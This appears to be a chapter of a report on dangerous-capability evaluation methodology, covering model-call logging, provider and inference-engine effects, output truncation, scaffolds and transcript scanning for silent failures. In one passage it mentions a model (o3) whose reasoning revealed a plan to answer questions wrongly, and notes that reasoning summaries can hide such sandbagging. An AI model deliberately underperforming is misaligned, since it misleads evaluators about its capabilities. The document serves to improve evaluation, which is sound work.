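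For every model call, Inspect logs an event with the input messages, available tools, settings and output, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event*. The event can also include the raw request and response. The institute's *Log Files* explains that, by default, Inspect records these only for the first few calls to each model and for every call that ends in an error. With the option `--log-model-api`, Inspect records them for all calls. If an evaluator connects Inspect to a new provider with custom code, that code determines whether the log includes raw calls at all, according to the institute's *Model APIs*.

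The first few calls are enough to catch a wrong system prompt or a missing tool. They are less useful for catching silent failures that develop later, such as an error in how the software converts a very long history. The calls affected by these later failures still succeed, so they don't trigger the rule about errors.

The reason not to log everything is that it takes a lot of storage. Each call sends the whole conversation again, so a run of 100 calls that each add 1,000 tokens sends about 5 million tokens, only 100,000 of them new. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses its logs better, which has made logs of tests like Cybench about ten times smaller. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the results of a few runs may determine how a developer releases a model, the full record is usually worth the space.

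### Open weights and closed services

An evaluator can get all four records for an open-weight model. They can run the template and tokenizer on their own computer, save the result, and check that it contains the password. They also need to note the exact version of each component. For example, Moonshot repaired Kimi K2's template after release, so two evaluators who report testing "Kimi K2" may have given it different input.

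If another company runs the model, an evaluator who has the weights can work out what the model *should* have read, but not what it did read. For example, Moonshot's official service changes the conversation before it reaches Kimi K2. Each tool call has an identifier, which should be in a particular format. When the history contains identifiers in another format, the model may imitate them, and vLLM's parser discarded some valid tool calls for this reason. Moonshot avoids the problem by renaming the identifiers in the history, so the rendered prompt doesn't match the evaluator's request.

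With closed services, the evaluator's record normally ends at the raw request and response, and even those have gaps. The largest gap is the model's reasoning. Anthropic documents that its service returns a summary of the reasoning, never the raw chain of thought. Many of its models return no reasoning text by default, including Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, so an evaluator who wants summaries has to request them. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries.

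A summary of a model's reasoning may omit evidence that the model wasn't trying. The o3 model revealed in its reasoning that it planned to answer physics questions wrongly, and a summary might have left that sentence out. Evaluators should still request summaries, since a suspicious one is a reason to investigate. But a summary with no suspicious reasoning is only weak evidence that the model was willing to do the task.

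Reasoning from one step can also be part of the input to the next. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'*, the documentation of a program that connects software to many providers, compares how two of them handle this. With OpenAI's Responses interface, the company keeps the reasoning on its own servers and the client sends only an identifier for the previous response, so an evaluator with a complete copy of the request still can't see the reasoning. Anthropic has the client store the reasoning and return it with the tool's output. If a scaffold leaves it out, the request fails with an error, so the omission isn't silent.

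Even then, the evaluator may not know how much of the returned reasoning reaches the model. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* stated that the company's service could strip out reasoning from earlier turns. It also described encrypting reasoning that the company's safety systems had flagged, so that the model could read it on the next step but the client couldn't. The rules differ for later models, so evaluators should check the documentation for the exact model they test and save a copy with their results, because the page may change before anyone questions the score.

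### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

An audit published in September 2026 measured how much these details can change a score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with a total of 48,662 questions. These were question-and-answer tests, mostly multiple choice, in which the model had no tools and took no actions. The researchers describe each score as the output of nested stages:

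*score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))*

The innermost stage is *D*, the dataset. *P* turns each question into a prompt, including the chat format. *I* is inference, in which the model *m* generates a reply under particular settings. *E* extracts an answer from the reply and marks it, and *A* combines the marks into a score. Each stage works only with what the previous one produced, so even a perfect grader can't recover an answer that the model was never able to write.

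Berriche and colleagues broke these stages down into nine settings per benchmark, or 72 in total. The benchmarks' documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of these settings.

The largest prompt effect came from a one-letter placeholder. The prompt for CyberMetric, a set of 500 questions, requires every reply to take the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the letter of the right option. Four of the ten models mishandled this instruction. Gemma-4 mostly repeated the placeholder, and Foundation-Sec, a model specialised in cybersecurity, returned nothing for 490 questions. The grader marked all of these replies wrong. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, while the median for unaffected models was 91.9%. Removing the placeholder restored valid replies from all four models. The gap of 90.9 percentage points doesn't show how much the placeholder lowered Foundation-Sec's score, because the comparison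 is with other models and Foundation-Sec might have scored below their median anyway.

The evidence on inference settings is better because it compares a model with itself. RedSage-Bench uses a *stop sequence*, a string that ends the reply as soon as the model generates it. Here the string is a line break, which makes sense if the expected reply is a single letter. But Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and its reasoning contained a line break. The software ended every reply there and passed on an empty text, so the model scored 0.0%. When the researchers removed the stop sequence, gave the model room to finish, and stripped out the reasoning before looking for the answer, it scored 85.9% on the same questions.

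A benchmark's code can also differ from its paper in ways that change scores. CyberMetric's paper specifies random sampling, but its released code uses default settings, which in practice meant always choosing the most likely next token. Primus-Merged, another cybersecurity model, scored 17.2% with the code's settings and 57.2% with the paper's, mainly because it followed the answer format more often with the paper's settings.

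A result from a CTI-Bench task should discourage evaluators from excluding replies they can't read. Software could extract an answer from only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both answers were correct. Counting only those two replies gives a score of 100%, and counting the rest as wrong gives 0.2%. Both scores are far from the 70.9% the model achieved when the researchers reran the task with their own standardised settings.

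They also standardised the other benchmarks as far as they could. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On one benchmark, all four cybersecurity models fell three to seven places, while Gemma-4 rose six. A developer that used that benchmark's original ranking to decide which models needed closer testing might have chosen the wrong ones.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to agents. Berriche and colleagues think mechanical faults such as bad stop sequences may occur in other fields, but they didn't test this. An agent that writes one malformed reply may get an error message and recover, which a model answering a single question can't do. But an agent run contains hundreds of calls to the model, usually all with the same settings. If a stop sequence cuts off the reasoning on every call, the agent never requests a tool, and its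 transcript shows a series of empty messages.

### Replies cut short

A limit on the length of each reply can have much the same effect as a bad stop sequence. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and varied only this limit, keeping the same prompts, model weights and scoring rule.

| Output limit (tokens) | Replies that hit the limit | Correct answers |
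|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A harness designed for one-letter answers may by default give a model only eight tokens to solve a mathematics problem, a limit nobody would choose deliberately. The middle rows are more worrying because a score of 51.55% is plausible for a mediocre model, and a reader couldn't tell from the score that the software cut off more than half of the replies.

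The remedy is to report the *truncation rate*, the share of replies cut off by the limit. Verma recommends raising the limit on a small set of practice problems until the rate is near zero and the score stops rising, after which a low score needs another explanation.

Reasoning models need special care because their reasoning usually counts towards the limit. In a separate run with reasoning turned on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used the whole limit on reasoning and wrote no answers. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the scoring software picked up some correct numbers from the unfinished reasoning.

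Agents have a token limit on every call, just as models do on question-and-answer tests such as GSM8K. If the model runs out of tokens while reasoning, its reply contains no tool request, and a scaffold may treat that as a decision to stop. If it runs out halfway through writing an exploit, the scaffold may save half a program. The raw response usually records why each reply ended, so an evaluator can calculate the truncation rate for a run. A low rate isn't always reassuring, because the few replies that hit the limit may be the long ones in which the agent wrote its exploit.

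### Checking input that the provider won't show

Evaluators who test closed services can still check some of what the model received. The easiest way is to compare input token counts, which providers normally report for each call. Suppose the agent in the cyber range opens a configuration file of about 1,200 tokens. The provider reports 8,300 input tokens for the call in which the agent asked for the file and 8,390 for the next call. The agent's request accounts for about 50 of the extra 90 tokens, so the tool's reply added only about 40, and most of the file is missing. Tokens that the provider adds don't affect this comparison if they are the same in both calls.

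The method can miss a failure or suggest one that didn't happen. A ten-token password adds too little to the count to notice, and a count can't distinguish the right file from an old copy of the same length. If the provider drops some earlier reasoning between the two calls, the input may shrink even though the file arrived. Providers also offer tools that count tokens in advance, but Anthropic's *Token counting* describes the result as an estimate that may include tokens the company adds automatically. A difference of a thousand tokens therefore needs an explanation, but a difference of a few does not.

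For short or important text, a marker works better. The evaluator puts a random string in the file and asks the model to repeat it. With eight random digits, a model that never received the string has a 1 in 100 million chance of guessing it. Several markers can show where text was cut. If the scaffold keeps only the first 500 lines of a file and the password is on line 900, the evaluator could put markers on lines 1, 450 and 899. The model would return only the first two, so the evaluator would know the password had been lost.

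If the model repeats the digits correctly, that is strong evidence that it received the file's contents. Failure to repeat them is not strong evidence of a delivery problem, since the model may have overlooked the digits or refused because the file looks like stolen data. Before concluding that the scaffold is at fault, the evaluator should put the digits directly in the user's message and see whether the model can repeat them.

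Evaluators can also compare paired runs that differ in a single component. They could run the cyber range with and without the password in the file. If the agent reaches the database in 12 of 20 runs with the password and in none of 20 without it, the password clearly reached the agent. Zero successes in both sets would be inconclusive, because the agent may have received the password and been unable to use it. Paired runs are therefore least informative when the agent never succeeds, which is the result that most needs checking. They work better when the outcome is simpler than a successful attack. For example, adding the tool descriptions to a request should raise its token count by roughly the length of those descriptions.

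Checking what the model read can interfere with the test. An agent that finds a line of random digits next to a password may treat the digits as a possible trap, and an instruction to repeat them adds a second task. Asking the model what it received also relies on its own report, which can be mistaken or made up, so a yes to "Did you get the whole file?" is weak evidence that it did.

The self-report problem is smaller with random markers, because a model can't correctly report eight digits that it never received. Evaluators can avoid interfering with the scored runs by doing the checks in separate sessions that don't count towards the result. They would copy the messages from a scored run up to the point where the agent opened the file, add the markers, and ask the model to report them. Token counts don't need separate sessions, because the provider reports them anyway.

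A successful check in a separate session shows that the software can deliver the file, but not that it did so in each scored run. The provider may change something between sessions, or treat a short conversation differently from a long one. Evaluators can reduce this risk by repeating the check before, during and after the scored runs, with the same settings and conversation length as those runs.

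None of these checks can show the text that a provider adds for its own purposes. An unexplained surplus of tokens suggests that the provider added text, but only the provider can say what it added. Inspect records the identifiers that OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers assign to each request, even when raw logging is off, except for requests sent in batches. An evaluator can give the provider the identifier of a failed call and find out what the model received, if the provider still has the record and is willing to share it.

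## How the provider changes the result

An evaluator who reports that a model solved 30% of a set of cyber tasks has tested one provider's service, through one interface, over a few days. Another provider may run the same weights and get a different score. So if GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, fails to break into a server in such a test, the evaluator can conclude only that it failed as that service ran it on those dates, not that the model cannot break in.

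The difference matters most for open-weight models, because an attacker can pick any provider or rent hardware and run the model directly. If the evaluator used a service that handles tool calls badly, the attacker may get much better results than the evaluator did.

A provider can change a result in four ways:

- *Numerical computation.* Hardware and software differ in how they round numbers, so two services can generate different text from the same weights and prompt.
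- *Interface and parameter support.* A service may reject, ignore or alter a setting or a tool description.
- *Reliability.* Requests may time out, hit a rate limit or come back incomplete.
- *Safety filtering.* Software outside the model may block a request or a reply.

Rounding mostly adds noise, which averages out over repeated runs. A provider that ignores a setting or applies a filter can lower the score in every run, and more runs then make the wrong score look more certain.

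### The same weights in different software

An *inference engine* is the software that loads a model's weights and generates text. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested whether the choice of engine changes benchmark scores. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on five engines and compared each engine with a reference, the Hugging Face Transformers library. The scores should have matched, because the weights, prompts and graphics processor stayed the same and the engines always had to choose the most likely next token.

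The same model often scored nearly the same across providers. Qwen3 30B's scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems varied by only 0.09 percentage points. But DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored 78.47% with the reference and 61.87% on Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Its answers with the reference and on Ollama differed on more than 360 of the 1,319 problems.

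Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of that gap. One is a *repetition penalty*, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens already in the text. Turning it off raised the score by 11.67 points. The other is a beginning-of-text marker, which Ollama added before the prompt even though the researchers had applied the chat template themselves and chosen the option to send text unaltered. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points. The researchers measured these gains separately, so the two can't simply be added together. An evaluator could easily miss both defaults, since neither appears in the request. A repetition penalty might do even more damage to an agent, which has to copy file paths, addresses and passwords exactly.

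The rest of the variation comes from rounding. Computers add long lists of numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the last digits. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and so the rest of the reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number of requests processed together, the number of graphics processors and their version can all change a model's replies. Users of a hosted service can't control these factors.

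Rounding affected scores less than the worst defaults did, and in no consistent direction. For example, most engines save time by reusing earlier computation for the start of a prompt. When Pape and colleagues turned this off, the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, rose by 3.54 points (seven questions) on Ollama and fell by 0.51 points (one question) on another engine, llama.cpp.

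In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the software from that of its default settings. They ran three models of about a billion parameters each in five frameworks, on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. In the strictest mode they fixed every setting and removed random sampling, while in the loosest they let each framework use its own defaults.

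Variance between frameworks was about 39% as large in the strictest mode as in the loosest. The researchers treat this as a rough way to separate the effect of the software from that of the settings, because the two can interact. The effect also depended heavily on the model. In the strictest mode, Llama 3.2 1B's scores on Ollama differed from the baseline by an average of 5.5 points, while Gemma 3 1B's average difference was at most 1 point in any framework.

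Unless the evaluator set a limit, vLLM stopped each reply after 16 tokens and the Hugging Face frameworks after 20, while Ollama had no limit. An agent can rarely finish a tool call in 16 tokens.

Neither study tested agents, and both used models far smaller than those at the frontier. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that small differences can spread in a multi-step task, because one changed decision leads to a different tool call and a different reply. This makes single runs hard to reproduce, but there is no obvious reason it should make the agent worse on average. The defaults are a bigger problem for a capability test because they can consistently lower the score.

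The engine can also affect whether a model cooperates. Pape and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training) varied by 8.9 points between engines. An evaluator may therefore get fewer refusals on one engine than on another.

### Requests that fail before the model runs

SecEval, one of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, limits each answer to five tokens. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected every request to GPT-5.4 and returned an error message. The benchmark's software searched these messages for answer letters, and a few accidental matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. When the researchers raised the limit to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

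Azure had reported the problem on every request. The failure became silent only because the scoring software treated error messages as answers.

Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, gave small models a coding task that required several tool calls. Ollama refused every request to Phi-3 and Gemma-3 because their templates were not marked as supporting tools. After retrying, the harness wrote "Failed to get response after multiple retries" into the transcript as though it were the model's reply. A score based on tool calls would have been 0% for both models, although neither had run.

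Other serving software treated the same request differently. This is what happened with Phi-3:

| Software | Response to a request that included tools |
|---|---|
| Ollama | Refused it |
| llama.cpp | Ran the model, which replied in text |
| vLLM | Refused it until the researchers turned on two options, then ran the model, which replied in prose |
| SGLang | Ran the model and returned its reply as text, without a structured tool call |

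These results may not last, because the models are small and old and the refusals depend on the version of Ollama. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model accessed through a cloud service, made valid tool calls on every turn. But a harness that records a refused request as the model's reply would make the same error when testing a frontier model.

The choice of interface can also lower a model's score even when every request succeeds. Most providers accept requests in the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, so evaluators don't have to write separate code for each one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, notes that some developers report better scores through other interfaces. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between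 its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers.

The MiniMax figure is the developer's own claim, and Epoch AI did not check it. One possible explanation is that the two interfaces treat the model's earlier reasoning differently, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do. If the claim is roughly right, an evaluator who uses the standard interface for convenience could seriously underestimate an agent's capabilities.

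Providers also differ in the tool descriptions they accept. Zhu and colleagues point out that OpenAI's strict mode requires a tool's description to mark every field as mandatory, while Google's Gemini accepts only part of the usual description format. An evaluator testing models from both providers may have to write two versions of the same tool and check that they offer the agent the same actions.

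### One open model, many services

Epoch AI measured the combined effect of these problems by running open models on GPQA-Diamond through many providers. The models were gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. It averaged four runs for each combination, retried failed requests up to three times, and scored any remaining error as a wrong answer.

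Scores varied by provider for every model, though by different amounts. Providers served GLM-4.6, a newer model, noticeably worse than established models like Qwen3. Epoch AI says new releases often come with bugs that providers fix over time. This is a problem for safety testing because evaluators want results soon after a release, when the service is least reliable.

Several faults turned up:

- Some services returned rate-limit errors, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, a *request router* that passes each request on to one of many providers.
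- Some returned empty or incomplete replies that had not reached the output limit.
- Some enforced a lower output limit than they advertised, even when the request asked for more. Epoch AI left out providers whose known limits were too low for the test.
- For gpt-oss-120b, Amazon Bedrock did not get the right reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

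A lost reasoning setting is the hardest fault to spot, because the replies are complete and the score is plausible. An evaluator can check for it by sending a few hard questions at each reasoning level and comparing how many tokens the model uses. If the counts barely change between levels, the setting probably isn't reaching the model.

Epoch AI warns that it scored errors as failures in order to compare providers. On its own benchmarking site, it normally clears all errors before reporting a score. If a model correctly answers 80% of the questions that reach it but 15% of requests fail, it scores 68% when errors count as wrong answers. That score is useful to a customer choosing a service, but it is a poor measure of what the model knows.

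Agents are more exposed to such errors because each run makes many requests. If 1% of requests failed at random and the harness ended a run at the first failure, only about 13% of runs (0.99²⁰⁰) would complete 200 requests. Retries solve most of this if failures are independent, but a retry a second later may hit the same rate limit.

Small gaps between providers may be due to chance. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures (a setting that controls randomness) with gpt-oss on the same 198 questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. OpenRouter also paid for the experiments on its platform, although Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control. But others have found similar variation between providers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes "surprising differences"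 when the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b through several providers. Scores varied most on a mathematics competition, for which the company averaged 32 runs per provider.

Using a single provider doesn't remove all the variation. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used eight models through OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence. They set the temperature to zero, which should make the output repeatable. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual providers. When they ran the same task on their own hardware, the results were perfectly reproducible.

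### Blocked requests and substituted models

Some providers run safety filters outside the model. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Azure OpenAI, which can block requests under its content policy. Like Anthropic's blocks on early runs with Claude Opus 4.8, such a rejection is not direct evidence of what the model can do. (A later section covers how often providers blocked runs in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.)

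Filters are harder to correct for than rate limits because they are most likely to block the agent when it is doing what the evaluation is meant to measure. Suppose that in 100 runs of the cyber range, the agent starts writing a working exploit in 20, and half of those would succeed without a filter. The true success rate is 10%. A filter blocks 16 of the 20, and the agent succeeds in 2 of the other 4. The measured rate is 2%, and excluding the blocked runs only raises it to 2.4% (2 out of 84), because the agent had started writing a working exploit in all the excluded runs.

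The best solution is access without the filter, through an arrangement like OpenAI's special access programme for GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators without such access can still report how far the agent got before the provider blocked it, which may be enough to show part of the capability.

A provider could also answer a flagged request with a weaker model instead of blocking it. This would be more misleading, because the reply would look normal and the run would continue. Before testing a closed model, evaluators should ask the provider in writing whether it blocks or redirects requests, whether the response shows when it has done so, and whether they can get unfiltered access. The harness should record the model name returned with each response. If the name changes during a run, the evaluator should treat the run as a test of two models.

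A service that hosts an open-weight model may run a compressed version under the original name. Providers often *quantize* models, storing the weights with less precision to save memory. An evaluator can look for this by sending the same short prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy, then comparing how often each reply appears. A single different reply doesn't show that the model was compressed, because the output of an ordinary service also varies considerably.

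A clear statistical difference doesn't prove that the provider substituted a model. For example, Ollama's default settings changed more than a quarter of the DeepSeek model's GSM8K answers even though the weights were at the same precision. Epoch AI notes that methods for detecting quantization need a correctly configured local copy, knowledge of the provider's engine, and control of settings such as the random seed, which some providers don't offer. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model to compare against, so they can check only whether the service changes over time.

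### Two institutes, the same scenarios

In 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran the same evaluation with separately built software. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 everyday tasks in which an agent had to handle private information properly. In one, the agent had to e-mail a meeting summary to another company and leave out a note about possibly suing that company. The evaluation tests data handling, not dangerous capability, and involves no attacker.

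Each institute designed six tasks and ran all 12 tasks ten times with the same three models, which the report calls A, B and C. The institutes agreed on the criteria and used the same model as grader. But Singapore used its own software and simulated or local tools, while Korea used Inspect and some live services. The agent talked directly to a simulated user in Singapore's version, but had to call a tool to ask the user a question in Korea's. Singapore limited runs to 60 steps and Korea to 150 messages, which aren't directly comparable.

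The share of fully correct and safe runs differed most for model B on the Singapore tasks. Model B met every criterion in 35 of 60 runs (58.3%) with Singapore's software and 21 of 60 (35.0%) with Korea's. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in a hundred, but at least one such gap is more likely across six comparisons. The other five gaps were under five percentage points.

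The ranking of the models also changed. The table shows the share of correctness criteria that each model met on the Korean tasks. The published figures exclude 17 runs that Singapore's software stopped at its limit. The middle column includes them, on the harsh assumption that they met none of their criteria.

| Model | Singapore, as published | Singapore, with stopped runs | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
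| A | 86.4% | 81.3% | 90.2% |
| B | 93.5% | 86.5% | 84.5% |
| C | 89.7% | 79.0% | 74.2% |

In the published figures, model C ranks second in Singapore and last in Korea. When the stopped runs are included, C ranks last in both, because Singapore had stopped eight of C's runs, more than for either of the other models. So at least part of the disagreement may come from a rule about which runs to count.

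The agents also had different opportunities to make mistakes. A safety criterion, such as keeping a secret out of an e-mail, applies only if the agent sends the e-mail. For model C on the Korean tasks, 2.5% of safety criteria did not apply in Singapore's runs and 19.1% did not apply in Korea's. Baek and colleagues report this rate next to the safety score so that an agent doesn't look careful merely because it never reached the risky step.

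The scaffold, tools, simulated user and limits all changed at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to any difference. It also wasn't designed to isolate the effect of the provider. It does show that sharing the tasks, models and grader isn't enough to reproduce a score. Some findings still held in both institutes' runs. Model B had the best safety score on both sets of tasks in both, which makes that result more convincing than if only one institute had found it.

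### Separating the model from the provider

To find out whether a low score comes from the model or the provider, an evaluator has to vary them separately. Suppose an evaluator runs two open models through two services, 20 times each, with everything else unchanged, and counts how often the agent reaches the database in the cyber range:

| | Service P | Service Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
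| Model Y | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

An evaluator who had used only service Q would conclude that Y is much more capable than X, although they are about equal on service P. The gap between 12 and 3 is unlikely to be chance, and Y works well on Q, so the fault is probably in how Q handles X. It might be a wrong template or a default that affects only one of the models. The evaluator should read X's raw requests and responses on Q to look for the cause.

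If both models had done badly on Q, a general problem such as rate limits would be more likely. If X had done badly on both services, that would be better evidence that X is weak, but the two services might still share an engine with the same bug. For open weights, the evaluator should therefore run one of the two tests on their own hardware or the developer's official service. Either could still give wrong results, since Pape and colleagues found no engine that was best for every model and test. For a closed model, the evaluator can compare the developer's service with a cloud company's, but cannot run the weights independently.

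The evaluator should alternate runs between the two services over the same days, because a provider may change its software from one week to the next. The evaluator should also repeat the evaluation on one service with nothing changed, to see how much scores vary between identical runs.

Full agent runs are expensive, but a simpler check can catch many faults first. The evaluator saves some conversations at the point where the agent should call a tool, sends them to each provider, and counts the valid calls. A check like this exposed vLLM's faults with Kimi K2. For some open models, OpenRouter now offers an option to route requests only to providers with high tool-calling accuracy. But a provider that passes on short conversations may still fail on long ones, so some of the saved conversations should come from late in a run.

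Readers also need to know which service produced the result. For a hosted model, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every setting, and any *system fingerprint*, a code that shows when the provider has changed its set-up. For a router, they also recommend reporting which provider answered each request and whether the router could retry or switch providers. Papers often omit such details even when they would be easy to report. Of 2,257 machine-learning papers in their survey that ran open models locally and released no code, only 36% named the engine.

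### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each?

Evaluators disagree about whether to hold the scaffold constant too. The scaffold can affect scores as much as the provider does. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The case for a common scaffold is that it makes models comparable. If one model scores 62 and another 58 with the same scaffold, tools and budget, the difference probably comes from the models. If each model has its own scaffold, the scores compare two complete systems, and the higher score may come from better scaffold engineering. Evaluators who tailor scaffolds may also keep adjusting them until they suit the test tasks, a danger Epoch AI also raises.

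Using the same scaffold for every model can still favour one model over another. Tang and Zheng compared two ways of offering tools, through the interface's built-in tool feature and as plain text in the prompt. With the built-in feature, Llama 3.2 made valid calls 60% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder 3B 23%. With plain text, Llama fell to 44% and Qwen rose to 84%. The figures are rough because each comes from eight runs, but an evaluator could have chosen either method in good faith, and the two methods ranked the models in opposite orders.

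Zhu and colleagues argue that scores from common and tailored scaffolds don't belong in one ranking, because a common scaffold compares models under stated conditions while tailored scaffolds compare whole agents. They suggest a separate test of robustness, in which the evaluator changes the conditions in ways announced beforehand and checks whether the conclusion still holds. Epoch AI similarly holds that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that measuring the frontier of capability requires leading products such as Claude Code.

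A decision about whether a model is dangerous depends more on the result from a scaffold tailored to that model, because an attacker wants the strongest agent they can build and doesn't need a fair comparison with other models. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's gains from better handling of its attempts to stop show how much capability a common scaffold can miss. A common scaffold is still useful for tracking progress between models because it stays the same, so better engineering is unlikely to explain a sudden rise in scores.

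A developer can always tailor a scaffold further, but may put much less effort into it when a high score would be unwelcome. So evaluators should report how many people worked on the scaffold, for how long, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. They should do the tailoring on a separate set of tasks, as METR advises in its guidelines. If the model then does much better with the tailored scaffold than with the common one on tasks not used for tailoring, the common scaffold was limiting the model's performance.

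## Finding silent failures in transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber study produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long. That is too much to read closely, so evaluators search transcripts with software and increasingly have another language model read them. Dubois and colleagues, from the UK institute, its American counterpart, METR and other groups, have collected current practice into a seven-step procedure.

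Their examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the institute (UK AISI) built with Meridian Labs, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. Scout runs *scanners*, functions that read part of a transcript and return a label or a count. Some search for fixed text, such as one that reads only tool outputs and lists every "command not found". Others ask a language model, called the reviewer below, a question about the transcript. Scout also accepts logs from software other than Inspect, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

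### The procedure

Applied to silent failures, the steps look like this:

1. *State the fault.* "Why did the agent fail?" is too vague to search for. "Did a tool return nothing when it should have returned something?" is specific enough.
2. *Confirm that the log contains what the search needs.* This usually means the full instructions, the tool outputs and the score. It also means keeping the broken runs. Dubois and colleagues drop empty and incomplete runs in their own example, which is ordinary data cleaning, but those runs are among the likeliest to contain a fault. A sample filter in METR's *Running Scans* keeps only runs that scored above 0.5. It is there to show how filters work, but anyone who copied it would miss most of the failures.
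3. *Read a sample.* Good candidates are runs that hit a limit, runs with tool errors, tasks with very uneven scores, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.
4. *Write a rule.* It should define each label and give examples of what fits and what doesn't.
5. *Have a model apply the rule.* The reviewer should cite the messages it relies on, because reviewers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Some start doing the task themselves or refuse to read it. Evaluators shouldn't count a refused scan as "no fault found".
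6. *Check the reviewer's labels against human labels.* The people doing the labelling should ideally not see the reviewer's answers first, and their sample should include runs that the reviewer did not flag. A new reviewer model needs a new check.
7. *Relate the labels to outcomes.* The evaluator compares how often the fault appears in solved and unsolved runs.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on refusals in capture-the-flag tasks. Their first method, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", missed many refusals because models word them in different ways. A reviewer with four defined categories did much better, with an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent had refused. (F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real, with *recall*, the share of real cases that the reviewer flags, and has a maximum of 1.) This figure is best treated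 as an illustration, because one researcher supplied the labels and the paper names GPT-5 as the validated reviewer in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next.

They then widened one category, "indirect refusal", to include agents that abandon a task and call it unsolvable. Some of these agents had blamed their container. This may be a sensible way to count refusals, but it could hide silent failures. If an agent in the cyber range stopped because its file reader was broken, and said so, the reviewer would record a refusal. A search for silent failures needs a separate label for agents that report a fault in the environment, and someone has to check whether the fault is real.

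### A rule for empty replies

Suppose an evaluator wants to find runs in which a tool returned nothing and the agent carried on as if it had worked. The rule could flag a run when all of these are true:

- A tool's reply is empty or contains only spaces.
- Within the next five messages, the agent claims a success or a finding that depends on that reply.
- Nothing else in the transcript supports the claim.

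A text search can check the first condition exactly and with little effort, but the other two need a reviewer. In the cyber range, the rule would flag a run in which the file reader returned blank output and the agent wrote, "The configuration file confirms that the database accepts remote logins."

It would also raise some false alarms:

| In the transcript | Why it may be harmless | What to change |
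|---|---|---|
| The agent copies a file, gets a blank reply and says the copy worked | Many commands print nothing when they succeed | Exempt these commands unless a later output contradicts the claim |
| A search returns nothing and the agent reports no matches | The blank reply is the answer | Repeat the search by hand in a copy of the environment |
| A program saves its results to a file, which the agent opens later | The evidence comes after the claim | Let the reviewer read the later messages |
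| The agent states a fact from the task instructions | The support comes before the blank reply | Give the reviewer the whole transcript |

The rule also misses the original version of the example, in which the agent took the blank reply to mean that the file was empty and looked elsewhere, because that agent never claimed a success. A second rule could catch this case by flagging any blank reply from a file that the set-up script had filled. The reviewer can apply that rule only if the evaluator tells it what the files contain.

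Human labels show how much to trust the count. Suppose the first rule flags 30 of 200 runs and a person confirms the fault in 18 of them, a precision of 60%. The person also reads 34 of the 170 unflagged runs and finds the fault in 2. At that rate, about 10 of the unflagged runs have the fault, so the total is about 28 and the rule's recall is about 64%. The estimate of 10 is rough because it comes from only two runs, but it is better than reporting 18 affected runs, which assumes the rule missed none.

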